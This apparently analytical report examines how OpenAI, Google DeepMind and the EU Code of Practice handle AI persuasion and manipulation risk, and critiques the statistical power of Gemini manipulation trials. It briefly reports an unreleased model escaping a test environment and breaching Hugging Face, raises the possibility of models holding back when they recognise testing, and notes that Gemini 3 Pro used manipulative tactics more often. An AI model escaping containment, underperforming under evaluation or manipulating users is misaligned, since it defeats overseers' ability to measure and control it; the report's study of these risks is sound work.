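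OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, and it decides what is acceptable partly by reviewing the tiers for each risk. It has no tiers for manipulation, so it is unclear what finding about manipulation could stop a release.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits these risks better than evaluating a model beforehand, though it writes in one passage that many of the risks "are best addressed" this way and in another that they "may be". The argument has some merit for influence operations, provided that the monitoring works, because much of the danger lies in networks of fake accounts and how they spread material, which a test of the model alone can't detect. It is weaker for a model that manipulates the person it is talking to, because researchers can recruit people and observe what happens before release.

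The two frameworks also define severe harm very differently.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Thousands killed or gravely injured | More than 50 killed |
| Financial harm | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
| Single incident required | No | Yes |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the newer thresholds are 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for money. A model also only has to "materially contribute" to the harm. Manipulation causing harm at this level is much easier to imagine, such as an online campaign that provokes a riot and kills 60 people, or a false rumor that starts a run on a bank. The requirement of a single incident makes the definition harder to meet, since a thousand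 separate frauds or a slow loss of trust in elections might not count as one. OpenAI presents the newer figures as examples of what its definition includes, so they may not be strict limits.

OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, because one describes its own approach to the most serious risks and the other explains how it complies with the law. It can therefore list manipulation in one and omit it from the other without contradicting itself. But the severity argument, probably its best reason for the 2025 removal, is much weaker under the 2026 definition, where OpenAI depends on the claim that testing before release is the wrong method.

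Under the new framework, OpenAI hasn't included manipulation in the headline results of its releases. The introduction to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives conclusions for the three Tracked Categories but not for manipulation. The GPT-6 Astra card, published in September, opens with the seven points that OpenAI considers most important about the launch's safety, none of which concerns persuasion or manipulation.

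### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons. An unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and breached security at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was early evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI wanted the framework to bring together monitoring, security and alignment (the work of making models behave as intended) across training and deployment. It also planned to involve outside organizations, but it didn't mention persuasion.

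Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dates from 2023. The five criteria and the removal of persuasion are more recent, so OpenAI could update the older parts without reconsidering either.

A staffing dispute that same week also gave some indication of OpenAI's priorities. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company denied a Financial Times claim that it had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement. Those are the three Tracked Categories, and the spokesperson mentioned no leader for persuasion or manipulation.

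By early December 2026, OpenAI had not published a new version of the framework. It was still applying the 2025 version on September 1, when it declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, although in April 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) proposes structured safety documentation for major training runs and describes a framework for these practices as work in progress. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18) has sections on containing models during research, testing and monitoring them inside the company, and preventing misuse and misalignment after release, but none on persuasion. The April 2025 decision therefore remains in force, and none of OpenAI's stated reasons for the rewrite would require it to change that decision.

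## Google DeepMind's case for a harmful-manipulation threshold

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated September 22, 2025, added harmful manipulation to its misuse risks, which already included cyberattacks and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. Version 3.1 followed on April 17, 2026, and kept the new threshold's wording. It was still the latest edition in late September, as Rijo reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

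Google DeepMind says early research suggests that manipulation is one of the areas where future models may be most likely to pose severe risks. It doesn't claim that its current models can do severe harm by manipulating people. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the threshold in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* and described it as putting the company's earlier research on manipulation into practice.

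Akbulut and colleagues add that small effects matter because a low level of harm to each person may amount to large-scale harm to a society. A chatbot can hold a huge number of conversations at once, so a tactic that works on a very small share of people could still affect many.

Listing manipulation also means that Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model for it before the first release outside the company, though it may skip this for small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The company should therefore learn whether a model is far more manipulative than its predecessors before the public starts using it. It will also have earlier results to compare with, which it would lack if it waited for proof of severe harm before measuring.

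### The threshold, clause by clause

A model reaches "harmful manipulation level 1" if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behavior in "identified high stakes contexts" as they interact with it, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

The change has to be substantial, so a statistically significant result isn't enough, because a trial with enough participants can detect a shift far too small to matter. The framework gives no figure, so Google DeepMind would need to decide how large a shift counts, preferably before seeing the results. "Systematically" presumably means that the model can do this reliably, across different people and occasions. Akbulut and colleagues found that effects differed between topics and between the United States, the United Kingdom and India, so showing this would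 require several trials in several places.

The model must also change both beliefs and behavior. Ratings alone can't show a change in behavior, so the evidence has to include tasks such as the petition and the donation. Read literally, the clause would exclude a model that frightens someone into sending money without changing their beliefs, though Google DeepMind probably doesn't intend that.

The framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the company focused on domains where its own experts considered severe harm "least remote". The published trials cover public policy, finance and health. Evidence for this clause requires an argument that a context is high-stakes and a trial in that context or a similar one. Such trials are hard to run ethically. In the health trials, as King describes them, researchers tracked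 which dietary supplements people preferred, a choice with much lower stakes than whether to accept cancer treatment. King says the company is exploring how to test higher-stakes situations ethically, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs.

A single conversation may be enough to cause a change, but the phrase "over the course of interactions with the model" also covers a model that gains someone's trust over several months. To detect such gradual change, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

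The last clause, on severe harm, is the most demanding. Harm is additional if it exceeds what would happen without generative AI, and expected harm combines the size of a harm with its probability. In a hypothetical case, there is a 10 percent chance that a group will use a chatbot to turn patients against a medical treatment, in a campaign that would reach five million of them. One in 500 would refuse the treatment who would have accepted it after reading leaflets instead, and one in 100 of those refusals would be fatal. The campaign would cause 100 additional deaths if it took place, so the expected number is 10.

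A trial could help estimate only the one-in-500 figure. The rest would have to come from research on malicious groups, how many people they can reach, and what happens to people who follow bad advice. The word "reasonably" suggests that Google DeepMind will accept informed judgment for these steps, and it has little alternative.

### Why the scope is misuse through conversation

The threshold covers only misuse, which Google DeepMind defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. King narrows this to "direct human-AI interactions". The threshold would therefore cover a political group that sets up a chatbot to mislead voters, but not one that uses the model to write thousands of fake articles, because the readers never interact with the model. It also excludes a chatbot that makes a lonely user dependent on it without anyone intending this.

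The framework doesn't explain why it draws the line here, but some reasons are fairly easy to infer. Propagandists could pay for misleading articles long before generative AI existed, but few could afford a patient conversation partner for every reader, so conversation is a likely way for a model to add harm. Developers can also test conversations before releasing a model, whereas the success of fake articles depends on social networks that a trial can't easily recreate.

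The focus on misuse also affects what Google measures. The company relies mainly on efficacy to judge whether a model is near the threshold, presumably because an attacker can instruct a model to manipulate people, so how often the model does so without instructions matters less.

### What happens if a model reaches the threshold

Before releasing such a model, Google DeepMind must consider how well it protects the model's weights and whether the risk that remains after its safeguards is acceptable.

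| | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the manipulation threshold | As above | Unchanged |
| Recommended security | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Review before release | Safety case | Residual risk assessment, supplemented by a safety case |
| Conditions for accepting the risk | Given as examples | Given as requirements |
| Lower, "tracked" levels | None | For CBRN and misalignment, but not manipulation |

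Security matters because someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards. Level 2 comes from a scale developed by RAND, a research organization. Google DeepMind created Level 2+ by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures may include background checks, an insider-threat team, and staff who can respond to an intrusion at any hour.

The company recommends Level 3 or 4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research. It asks for less for manipulation because it expects the harm to develop more slowly and considers social defenses against large-scale misuse viable. It thinks these reasons weigh against security measures that would substantially slow innovation. The framework doesn't describe the social defenses, but they might include journalism, public warnings and online platforms removing accounts.

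This reasoning resembles OpenAI's criterion that a harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI used the criterion to decide which risks belong in its framework, while Google DeepMind uses the speed of the harm to decide how much security to require. Google DeepMind's approach is more moderate, because a slow harm can still be severe. But it depends on people noticing the manipulation, and a company can't recall stolen weights if they notice too late.

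Version 3.1 raised the security level for CBRN, cyber and manipulation together but didn't change the explanation for manipulation. The increase therefore doesn't suggest that the company now considered manipulation more dangerous.

After developing safeguards for the release, Google DeepMind assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains despite those safeguards. The company considers how easily attackers could get around the safeguards, how widely it plans to release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. The safety case supplements this assessment, and an internal governance body must accept the result before the release. These requirements do not apply to internal use or further development, so the company could keep training a model that had reached the threshold.

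### An exploratory threshold with no lower level

Google DeepMind labels the manipulation threshold "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is "nascent", and it says that both the threshold and its assessment of the risk may change substantially. The company still set a security level and conditions for accepting the risk. It set neither for misalignment in Version 3.0, where it also called its approach exploratory. Version 3.1 dropped the label for misalignment, which leaves manipulation as the only exploratory threshold.

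It doesn't seem to have received less attention as a result. In the October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google spends about eleven pages assessing the model against the manipulation threshold, compared with about five for the CBRN threshold and two for cyber.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which sit below the CCLs and cover harm that is significant but not severe. A model that reaches a TCL gets a proportionate version of the same review. Google DeepMind created one TCL for CBRN and one for models that might evade human control, but none for manipulation or cyber. It said it may add others as its threat modeling develops.

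Manipulation seems well suited to a lower level, because it is much easier to imagine a chatbot cheating thousands of people out of their savings than causing a catastrophe. But the company may have found it hard to define a lower level while the upper one was still provisional.

The omission matters because the framework treats the risk from a model below every threshold as acceptable. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would agree to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without being jailbroken, while recent GPT and Claude models complied with almost none on extreme topics.

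Google had already concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below the manipulation threshold, so the framework didn't require a response. Outside testers working with Google had tried about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and found few overtly harmful answers, so results may depend on exactly what testers ask for. Google has other safety rules that could cover this behavior, and King says the company separately tests manipulation on dangerous topics. But with a tracked level, the framework's own review would have covered the model's willingness to refuse.

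### Criticism and replies

There appears to be little outside criticism of this threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared companies' dangerous-capability tests, but its comparison has no heading for manipulation and covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, which predates the threshold. The most detailed review of version 3.1 is *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a team member at GovAI, an AI policy research organization. The review is favorable overall and contains no complaint specific to manipulation, but several of its general points apply to the threshold.

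The framework doesn't explain the difference between significant and severe harm. The reviewer was writing about CBRN, where readers can at least picture the harm as a number of casualties. For manipulation, Google includes economic, physical and psychological harm as well as damage to democracy, and it doesn't say how much of any of these would be severe. A fixed number of deaths or dollars could leave out a stolen election, but a few worked examples of severe harm would help readers without creating that problem.

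A similar objection applies to the unnamed high-stakes contexts, because a company that chooses them privately could choose ones in which its model does badly. King reports that success in one domain didn't predict success in another, which is a good reason to test specific contexts, since a single score for manipulation in general would be misleading. The company may also need to revise its list as it learns more. But neither point explains why the framework can't name the current contexts.

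These gaps make it more important to know who interprets the terms. The GovAI reviewer found that the short governance section doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree, and that the framework doesn't say when outside experts would be involved.

Google also hasn't disclosed its alert threshold for manipulation. It wrote that Gemini 3 Pro's results "did not near alert thresholds", but readers can't tell how far below the threshold they were, or whether Google later changes it. Google has already recalibrated its alert threshold for CBRN. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached that threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro did not under the updated framework, which Google called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". In *Gemini 3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the model's own assessment of the recalibration, "scientifically defensible but structurally risky",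 and broadly agreed with it.

Google DeepMind could answer that there may be no single number to publish, because an alert threshold may combine trial results with expert judgment. A figure that made sense for one trial could also be wrong for the next if the comparison cards changed. But the company could give its criteria to an outside evaluator before each trial. It could then change its methods between trials and still show that it hadn't adjusted the standard to fit the result.

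The provision on rival models creates a different problem. When deciding whether to release a model, Google DeepMind may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same threshold with weaker safeguards, since its own release is then less likely to add much risk. It may also relax the recommended security if comparable models are less secure. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all. The provision also changes the baseline, because the threshold is based on harm relative to a world without generative AI, while the release decision can be based on harm relative to a world that already has a dangerous rival model.

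The provision is still a reasonable way to judge how much risk one release adds. A propagandist who can already use an equally manipulative model gains little from a second one, and Google DeepMind says that its security recommendations will have limited value unless the whole field adopts them. The provision also constrains the company when its rivals are more careful. Google could not have used GPT or Claude to excuse weak refusals on extreme topics, given the results that Kowal and colleagues reported in February 2026.

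The most basic objection is that manipulation is too speculative for a framework about severe harm. OpenAI's removal of persuasion implies a similar view, and the GovAI reviewer says that Google DeepMind could better justify its chosen thresholds. The company hasn't published a detailed path from a manipulative conversation to a catastrophe. But Google also describes its threat models for automated AI research as "abstract, uncertain, and novel", with no historical data, and doesn't try to calculate the resulting harm. If such uncertainty ruled out manipulation, it would also rule out automated research. An exploratory threshold also requires little of the company while models remain below it, mainly continued testing.

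## Google DeepMind's trials and how they informed the Gemini 3 Pro decision

Two months after adding the manipulation threshold to its framework, Google DeepMind had to decide whether a new model, Gemini 3 Pro, had reached it. In its November 2025 safety report, Google based its answer mainly on one trial with human participants. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published a much larger set of trials of the same model, whose results help show how much the first trial could have detected.

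### The November 2025 trial

Google recruited 610 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a crowd-working platform. Some chatted with a model instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, and the others read flashcards. As in the later policy trials, the researchers measured changes in ratings and willingness to sign a petition or donate.

Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the flashcards by a statistically significant margin on most measures. They did not differ significantly from each other. Google tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development, and the results it published are for the final one, so it could apply them directly to the model it was about to release. (For biological and chemical weapons, it ran the full set of tests on an earlier version and had to argue that little had changed since.)

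In a less reassuring automated test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when only supposed to help a simulated user reach a decision. Google said it saw no evidence that this made the model more effective. The lack of evidence is meaningful only if the human trial was large enough to reveal a difference.

### How the result became "CCL not reached"

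The alert threshold determines how much further Google has to investigate. In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. Google then gave it 13 more realistic challenges that simulate complete attacks. The model solved none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that it was still below the CCL.

Google found that the trial's results were not near the alert threshold, so manipulation didn't need a second stage, and Google recorded "CCL not reached". Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach a CCL in any other area either, so it met the framework's conditions for release, and Google approved the launch through its internal process.

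With this reasoning, Google doesn't have to estimate how much harm a manipulative model would do, since a model that is clearly below the lower level must also be below the higher one. But the reasoning depends on the size of the effect and on the alert threshold, which Google has not disclosed. The report shows its odds ratios only in a chart. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) later gave Gemini 3 Pro's highest odds ratio as 3.6, so the alert threshold must be higher than 3.6 if Google expresses it as an odds ratio.

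An estimate of 3.6 from a trial of this size is also imprecise. If it describes participants who crossed to the other side of the scale, and about a third of the card readers crossed, as in the later policy trials, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to more than 6. Google says it allows a safety margin for uncertainty when it decides whether a model may have reached a CCL. It doesn't say how large the margin is for manipulation, or whether it compares the threshold with the estimate or with the top of the interval.

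A model might also hold back if it recognized that it was being tested. Google ran automated checks for this in every risk area and found no examples, but it inspected transcripts by hand only for AI research and misalignment.

### How large a difference the trial could detect

A difference between two models can be real and still fail to reach statistical significance, because small groups vary a lot by chance. Researchers usually want a trial to have 80 percent power, meaning that it would find a real difference of a given size four times out of five. With two groups of *n* people each, and outcome rates of *p₁* and *p₂*, the smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly:

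2.8 × √[(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)) / *n*]

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and 0.84, which corresponds to 80 percent power.

The sample size is unclear. Google gives a total of 610 participants, and the note under its chart lists 421 people in the chat condition and 189 in the card condition "for each model", which also adds up to 610. If 421 different people had talked to each model, the trial would have needed at least 1,031 participants. So either Google ran a separate trial of 610 people for each model, or the two models shared the 421 chat participants.

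The shared reading is more likely. It accepts the total of 610 as stated, and "for each model" may describe the comparison rather than the group sizes. It also fits a simple design with three equal groups of about 203 people, one for each model and one for the cards. The card group had 189 people, and an even split of the 421 chat participants would put about 210 with each model. These numbers aren't conclusive, since a separate trial that deliberately assigned two people to the chat for every card reader would produce similar ones.

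If 40 percent of people sign a petition after talking to the older model, close to the rate in the later policy trials, the newer model would have to raise the rate to almost 50 percent with 421 people per model. The sum in the formula is 0.24 + 0.25, or 0.49. Dividing by 421 gives 0.00116, the square root is 0.034, and multiplying by 2.8 gives 9.6 percentage points. With 210 people per model, the required increase is between 13 and 14 points.

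Some outcomes were harder to compare. Only participants who initially opposed the model's position could switch to its side, and they made up a little under half of the participants in the later policy trials. The detectable differences below assume the same share in the November trial.

| Outcome with the older model | 421 people per model | 210 people per model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% sign a petition | 10 points | 13 to 14 points |
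| 40% of those opposed flip their belief | 14 points | 20 points |
| 15% donate | 7 to 8 points | 11 points |

These differences are large compared with the results of the later policy trials, where a manipulative chat had an advantage of only about 7 points over the cards for signing the petition. If a new model had doubled that advantage, the November trial would have had at most an even chance of detecting the increase. With 210 people per model, the chance falls to roughly 28 percent.

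The lack of a significant difference therefore means that Gemini 3 Pro was probably not dramatically more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it doesn't show that the two were equally persuasive. This matters little for the CCL, which requires a substantial effect and doesn't depend on a comparison with the previous model, but it matters more for Google's reply about manipulative tactics. If the more frequent tactics had persuaded an extra five people in every hundred to sign, the trial would have had a roughly 70 to 80 percent chance of missing the increase.

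### The nine trials published in March 2026

Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 participants, all of whom took part in tests of Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers ran one trial on each topic (public policy, finance and health) in each of the three countries. King describes these evaluations as the foundation for how the company tests its models for harmful manipulation.

In each trial, about a third of participants read cards, and the rest talked to a model with a hidden goal. The model had instructions either to use particular manipulative tactics (explicit steering) or to avoid inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant (non-explicit steering).

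The finance participants believed they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, then saw arguments for one of the funds, either from the model or on the cards. After choosing their final mix, they could ask to speak to a financial adviser. They also received an extra dollar, which they could keep or invest in their chosen mix. An invested dollar could double, keep its value or lose half of it, depending on how the funds performed.

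Those terms were generous, since anyone who thought a rise and a fall equally likely would expect to gain by investing. This may be why about half of the card readers invested. As described, the measure also counts people who invested in a mix that went against the model's advice, so part of the effect could come from greater confidence after a conversation.

In the health trials, participants chose a concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and compared two supplements, one stronger but riskier and the other gentler but slower or less reliable. They could ask to consult a health adviser, or give up some or all of their bonus for a trial pack. A fifth of the bonus bought a three-day supply, and the whole bonus bought a seven-day supply. The researchers had invented the supplements and the funds, so the money only appeared to be at stake.

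The two belief measures, strengthening and flipping, require different amounts of change. A belief counts as stronger only if it moves at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who starts at 60 has to reach 80. A belief counts as flipped if it crosses the midpoint, so someone who moves from 49 (opposing a policy) to 51 (supporting it) meets the standard.

The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards for all three countries combined, with 95 percent confidence intervals. "Commitment" is the petition or the request for advice, and "money" is the donation, investment or trial pack.

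| Outcome and instructions | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger belief, explicit | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Stronger belief, non-explicit | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Flipped belief, explicit | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Flipped belief, non-explicit | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
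| Commitment, explicit | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Commitment, non-explicit | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Money, explicit | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| Money, non-explicit | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The model changed what people believed more than what they did. In the policy trials, 49 percent of opponents switched sides after explicit steering, compared with 31 percent after the cards. But only 15 percent of participants donated, compared with 12 percent of card readers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model clearly affected decisions about money only in the finance trials, where 62 percent invested after explicit steering and 52 percent after the cards. In the health trials, it had no significant effect on behavior.

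The highest odds ratio, 4.76, is well above the 3.6 that Google DeepMind later gave as Gemini 3 Pro's maximum. The figures needn't conflict, because the November trial covered only the United Kingdom and its petition and donation tasks match those of the later policy trials. Still, this model could evidently achieve more than 3.6 against flashcards. Akbulut and colleagues don't compare their results with the alert threshold, so readers can't tell whether 4.76 would have crossed it.

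### Why finance looked so much worse than health

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation was highly effective in finance and least effective in health, but the proportions behind the odds ratios complicate this conclusion. Here are the shares of participants whose belief grew stronger, among those who were neutral or already leaned toward the favored side.

| Subject | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
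|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |

After explicit steering, beliefs grew stronger least often in finance and most often in health. Finance has the highest odds ratio because its cards did so badly, and the model shows no advantage in health because the cards there did so well. The researchers say strong cards may partly explain the health result, but for this measure the cards seem to explain most of it. The results for flipped beliefs support the researchers' conclusion better, since 65 percent of people in finance and 55 percent in health flipped their beliefs after explicit steering.

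The finance cards gave analysts' views on funds that participants had never heard of. The health cards looked like focus-group reviews, with lines such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!", and people may find a satisfied customer more convincing than an analyst. An alert threshold based on odds ratios would be easier to cross with the finance cards than with the health cards, even if the model were equally persuasive on both subjects.

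In health, the model did worse than the cards when it had no instructions to manipulate, and the cards don't explain why. Half of the participants who talked to it ended up with a stronger belief, compared with 58 percent of card readers, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers suggest that safety training on health topics made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions, which would make for a dull conversation. The participants' ratings fit this explanation. On a five-point scale, they gave the model 2.8 for being knowledgeable, compared with 4.3 in the policy trials, and they found it more repetitive.

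Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more willing to make commitments and spend money, although their beliefs grew stronger less often. These comparisons pool participants who chatted with the model and those who read cards, so they don't show that the model had a greater advantage in one country than in another. Still, people in different countries responded differently to the same tasks, which is a reason for caution about a release decision that rested on British participants alone.

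### More manipulative tactics, but little extra effect

In the policy trials, explicit steering raised the share of responses with a manipulative tactic from 8.8 to 30.3 percent. Yet 40 percent of participants signed the petition after explicit steering and 39 percent after non-explicit steering. The 95 percent confidence interval for this difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 2 points lower to 5.5 points higher with explicit steering. This is much better evidence that any effect is small than the November trial's, because each group had almost 1,200 people.

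One likely reason for the small effect is that participants in both groups mostly read ordinary arguments for the same position. Even when the model was instructed to manipulate, about 70 percent of its responses contained none of the eight tactics.

The counts of tactics are also uncertain. The language model that did the counting was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples but only 57 percent of the time on harder cases, judged against two people's labels. On a small sample of those harder cases, experts agreed only slightly with the model and hardly at all with the lay raters.

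Across all three subject areas, Akbulut and colleagues compared the two kinds of steering on twelve outcomes and found a significant difference in three. Explicit steering strengthened more beliefs in finance and health, and it also flipped more health beliefs. The largest difference was in flipped health beliefs, at 55 percent compared with 41 percent.

Instructions to manipulate mattered in health, so the policy result doesn't show that they never matter. It is hard to say why they mattered in health, because the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, and the two sets of instructions also differed in whether they prohibited misinformation. Invented facts about a supplement could have been more convincing than appeals to fear or guilt.

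The researchers corrected their results on individual tactics after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. In the corrected results, participants' beliefs changed less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources around the participant, such as the news media. The researchers didn't adjust for the number of links they tested, so a few may be due to chance.

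This evidence gives some support to Google's view that Gemini 3 Pro's more frequent use of tactics didn't necessarily make it more effective than its predecessor. The support is indirect because the March trials varied the instructions for one model and didn't compare two models.

### New trials and old results for later Gemini models

Google DeepMind has tested some later models on people and relied on earlier results for others. In February 2026, the company reported a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, focusing on its Deep Think mode, which uses more computation on a problem. The highest odds ratio for belief change was again 3.6, below the alert threshold. The company probably ran a new trial, since it measures efficacy with human participants, but the model card doesn't give the number of participants and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details.

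The identical figures are weaker evidence of equal persuasiveness than they seem. Each is the largest of several results, so the two may come from different outcomes, and the card gives no confidence interval for either.

The August card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), is clearer about the method, which it describes as "human behavioural studies" of one-on-one conversations. The model had some influence on beliefs and behavior but stayed below the alert threshold. The company acknowledges that its tests may not bring out everything a model can do. The card gives no odds ratio, so outsiders can't tell whether the result was higher or lower than 3.6.

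Google also assessed Gemini 4 Argon separately in its October 2026 report. The model cards for several smaller models instead cover the whole framework in a paragraph or two and refer to another model's results.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on the results for Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 3 Flash is less capable. In July 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* both relied on results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in September, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* relied on those for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each of these cards refers to a model that the company had tested directly, not one whose card relied on another model's results.

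The alert threshold is meant to make this possible by leaving a margin that lasts until the next regular round of testing. Google DeepMind tests sooner if it detects a significant jump in capability.

It is unclear how Google DeepMind would notice a jump in a model's ability to manipulate people. The general evaluations that Google lists as possible triggers for further testing cover areas such as coding, reasoning and the model's behavior, but Google doesn't mention one that measures influence on people. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 1,421 on GDPVal-AA, a benchmark of professional knowledge work, compared with 965 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google DeepMind found no material increase in the areas its framework covers. It ran additional tests for cybersecurity, where earlier models had crossed the alert threshold, but reported none for manipulation.

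The company may well be right, since better professional work needn't make a model more persuasive. Gemini 3 Pro was more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro in several areas without a detectable gain in persuasion. But if general ability doesn't predict persuasiveness well, then Gemini 3 Flash's lower capability is also weak evidence that it is less persuasive than Gemini 3 Pro. Relying on earlier results is easier to justify for the speech models that Google DeepMind (2026) covered in an August card. Those models translate and transcribe what other people say, so they have little opportunity to argue for anything.

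Reusing results also makes gradual change harder to notice. If each tested model were five points more persuasive than the one before, a trial the size of November's would usually show no significant difference at any step, even though four steps would total 20 points. Google DeepMind could detect the trend by comparing every tested model with the same cards and publishing the odds ratios with their intervals.

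## European rules and the practice of other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each used their own criteria to decide whether manipulation belongs in a framework about severe harm. The European Union gives developers less choice. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the official guide to doing so lists harmful manipulation among the risks they must always assess.

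The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out these rules. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission has accepted it as an adequate way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

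### What the Code counts as manipulation

The Code defines harmful manipulation as risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by using persuasion, deception or personalized targeting on large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition puts particular weight on multi-turn conversations and on influence that people can't reasonably detect.

The Code's definition is broader than Google DeepMind's threshold, which requires a change in both beliefs and behavior and covers only people who interact with the model. The Code's definition can also cover a model that writes thousands of misleading articles, or one that misleads only a few ministers or central bankers.

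The Code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk can be harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole if it can spread at scale, so damage to an election can count even if nobody is hurt. The Code also mentions how quickly a harm develops and how hard it is to reverse, but only as features that contribute to a systemic risk. OpenAI made a similar feature ("instantaneous or irremediable") a condition for tracking a risk.

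OpenAI's two best arguments for removing persuasion were that its harms are not severe enough and that people can usually undo them. A signatory that accepted both arguments would still have to assess manipulation. But because signatories have to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, a developer might use these arguments to conclude that the risk is low.

### Evaluation before release, with or without human participants

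For each of the four specified risks, a signatory works out scenarios, gathers background information, evaluates the model, and estimates the risk. It must complete this process before putting the model on the European market and monitor the model afterwards. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework suggests that monitoring may suit manipulation better than testing beforehand. Under the Code, OpenAI can put most of its effort into monitoring, but monitoring can't replace evaluation.

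The Code doesn't require trials with human participants. Its examples of evaluation methods include "human uplift studies", which measure what a model adds to people's abilities, along with question sets, simulations and adversarial testing. It also suggests surveying and interviewing members of the public to learn how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. A signatory may evaluate a model's capabilities, propensities, "and/or effects", so it could examine what a model writes without measuring whether anyone believes it.

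The Code arguably still favors human trials indirectly. It requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. Google DeepMind already tests manipulation on people before some releases, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could ask why another developer relies on conversations between two models. The developer could reply that the Code accepts a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk. That standard would be hard to meet with a test that has no human participants whose minds could change.

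A signatory that does run a trial has to show that its results are accurate and apply outside the test. Samwald and colleagues list large enough samples and a measure of statistical power as ways to show accuracy. Google's November 2025 trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between two models, so a measure of power would have been useful there. Signatories also have to draw out the model's capabilities as fully as a realistic attacker would, and in most cases they must let independent evaluators test it too.

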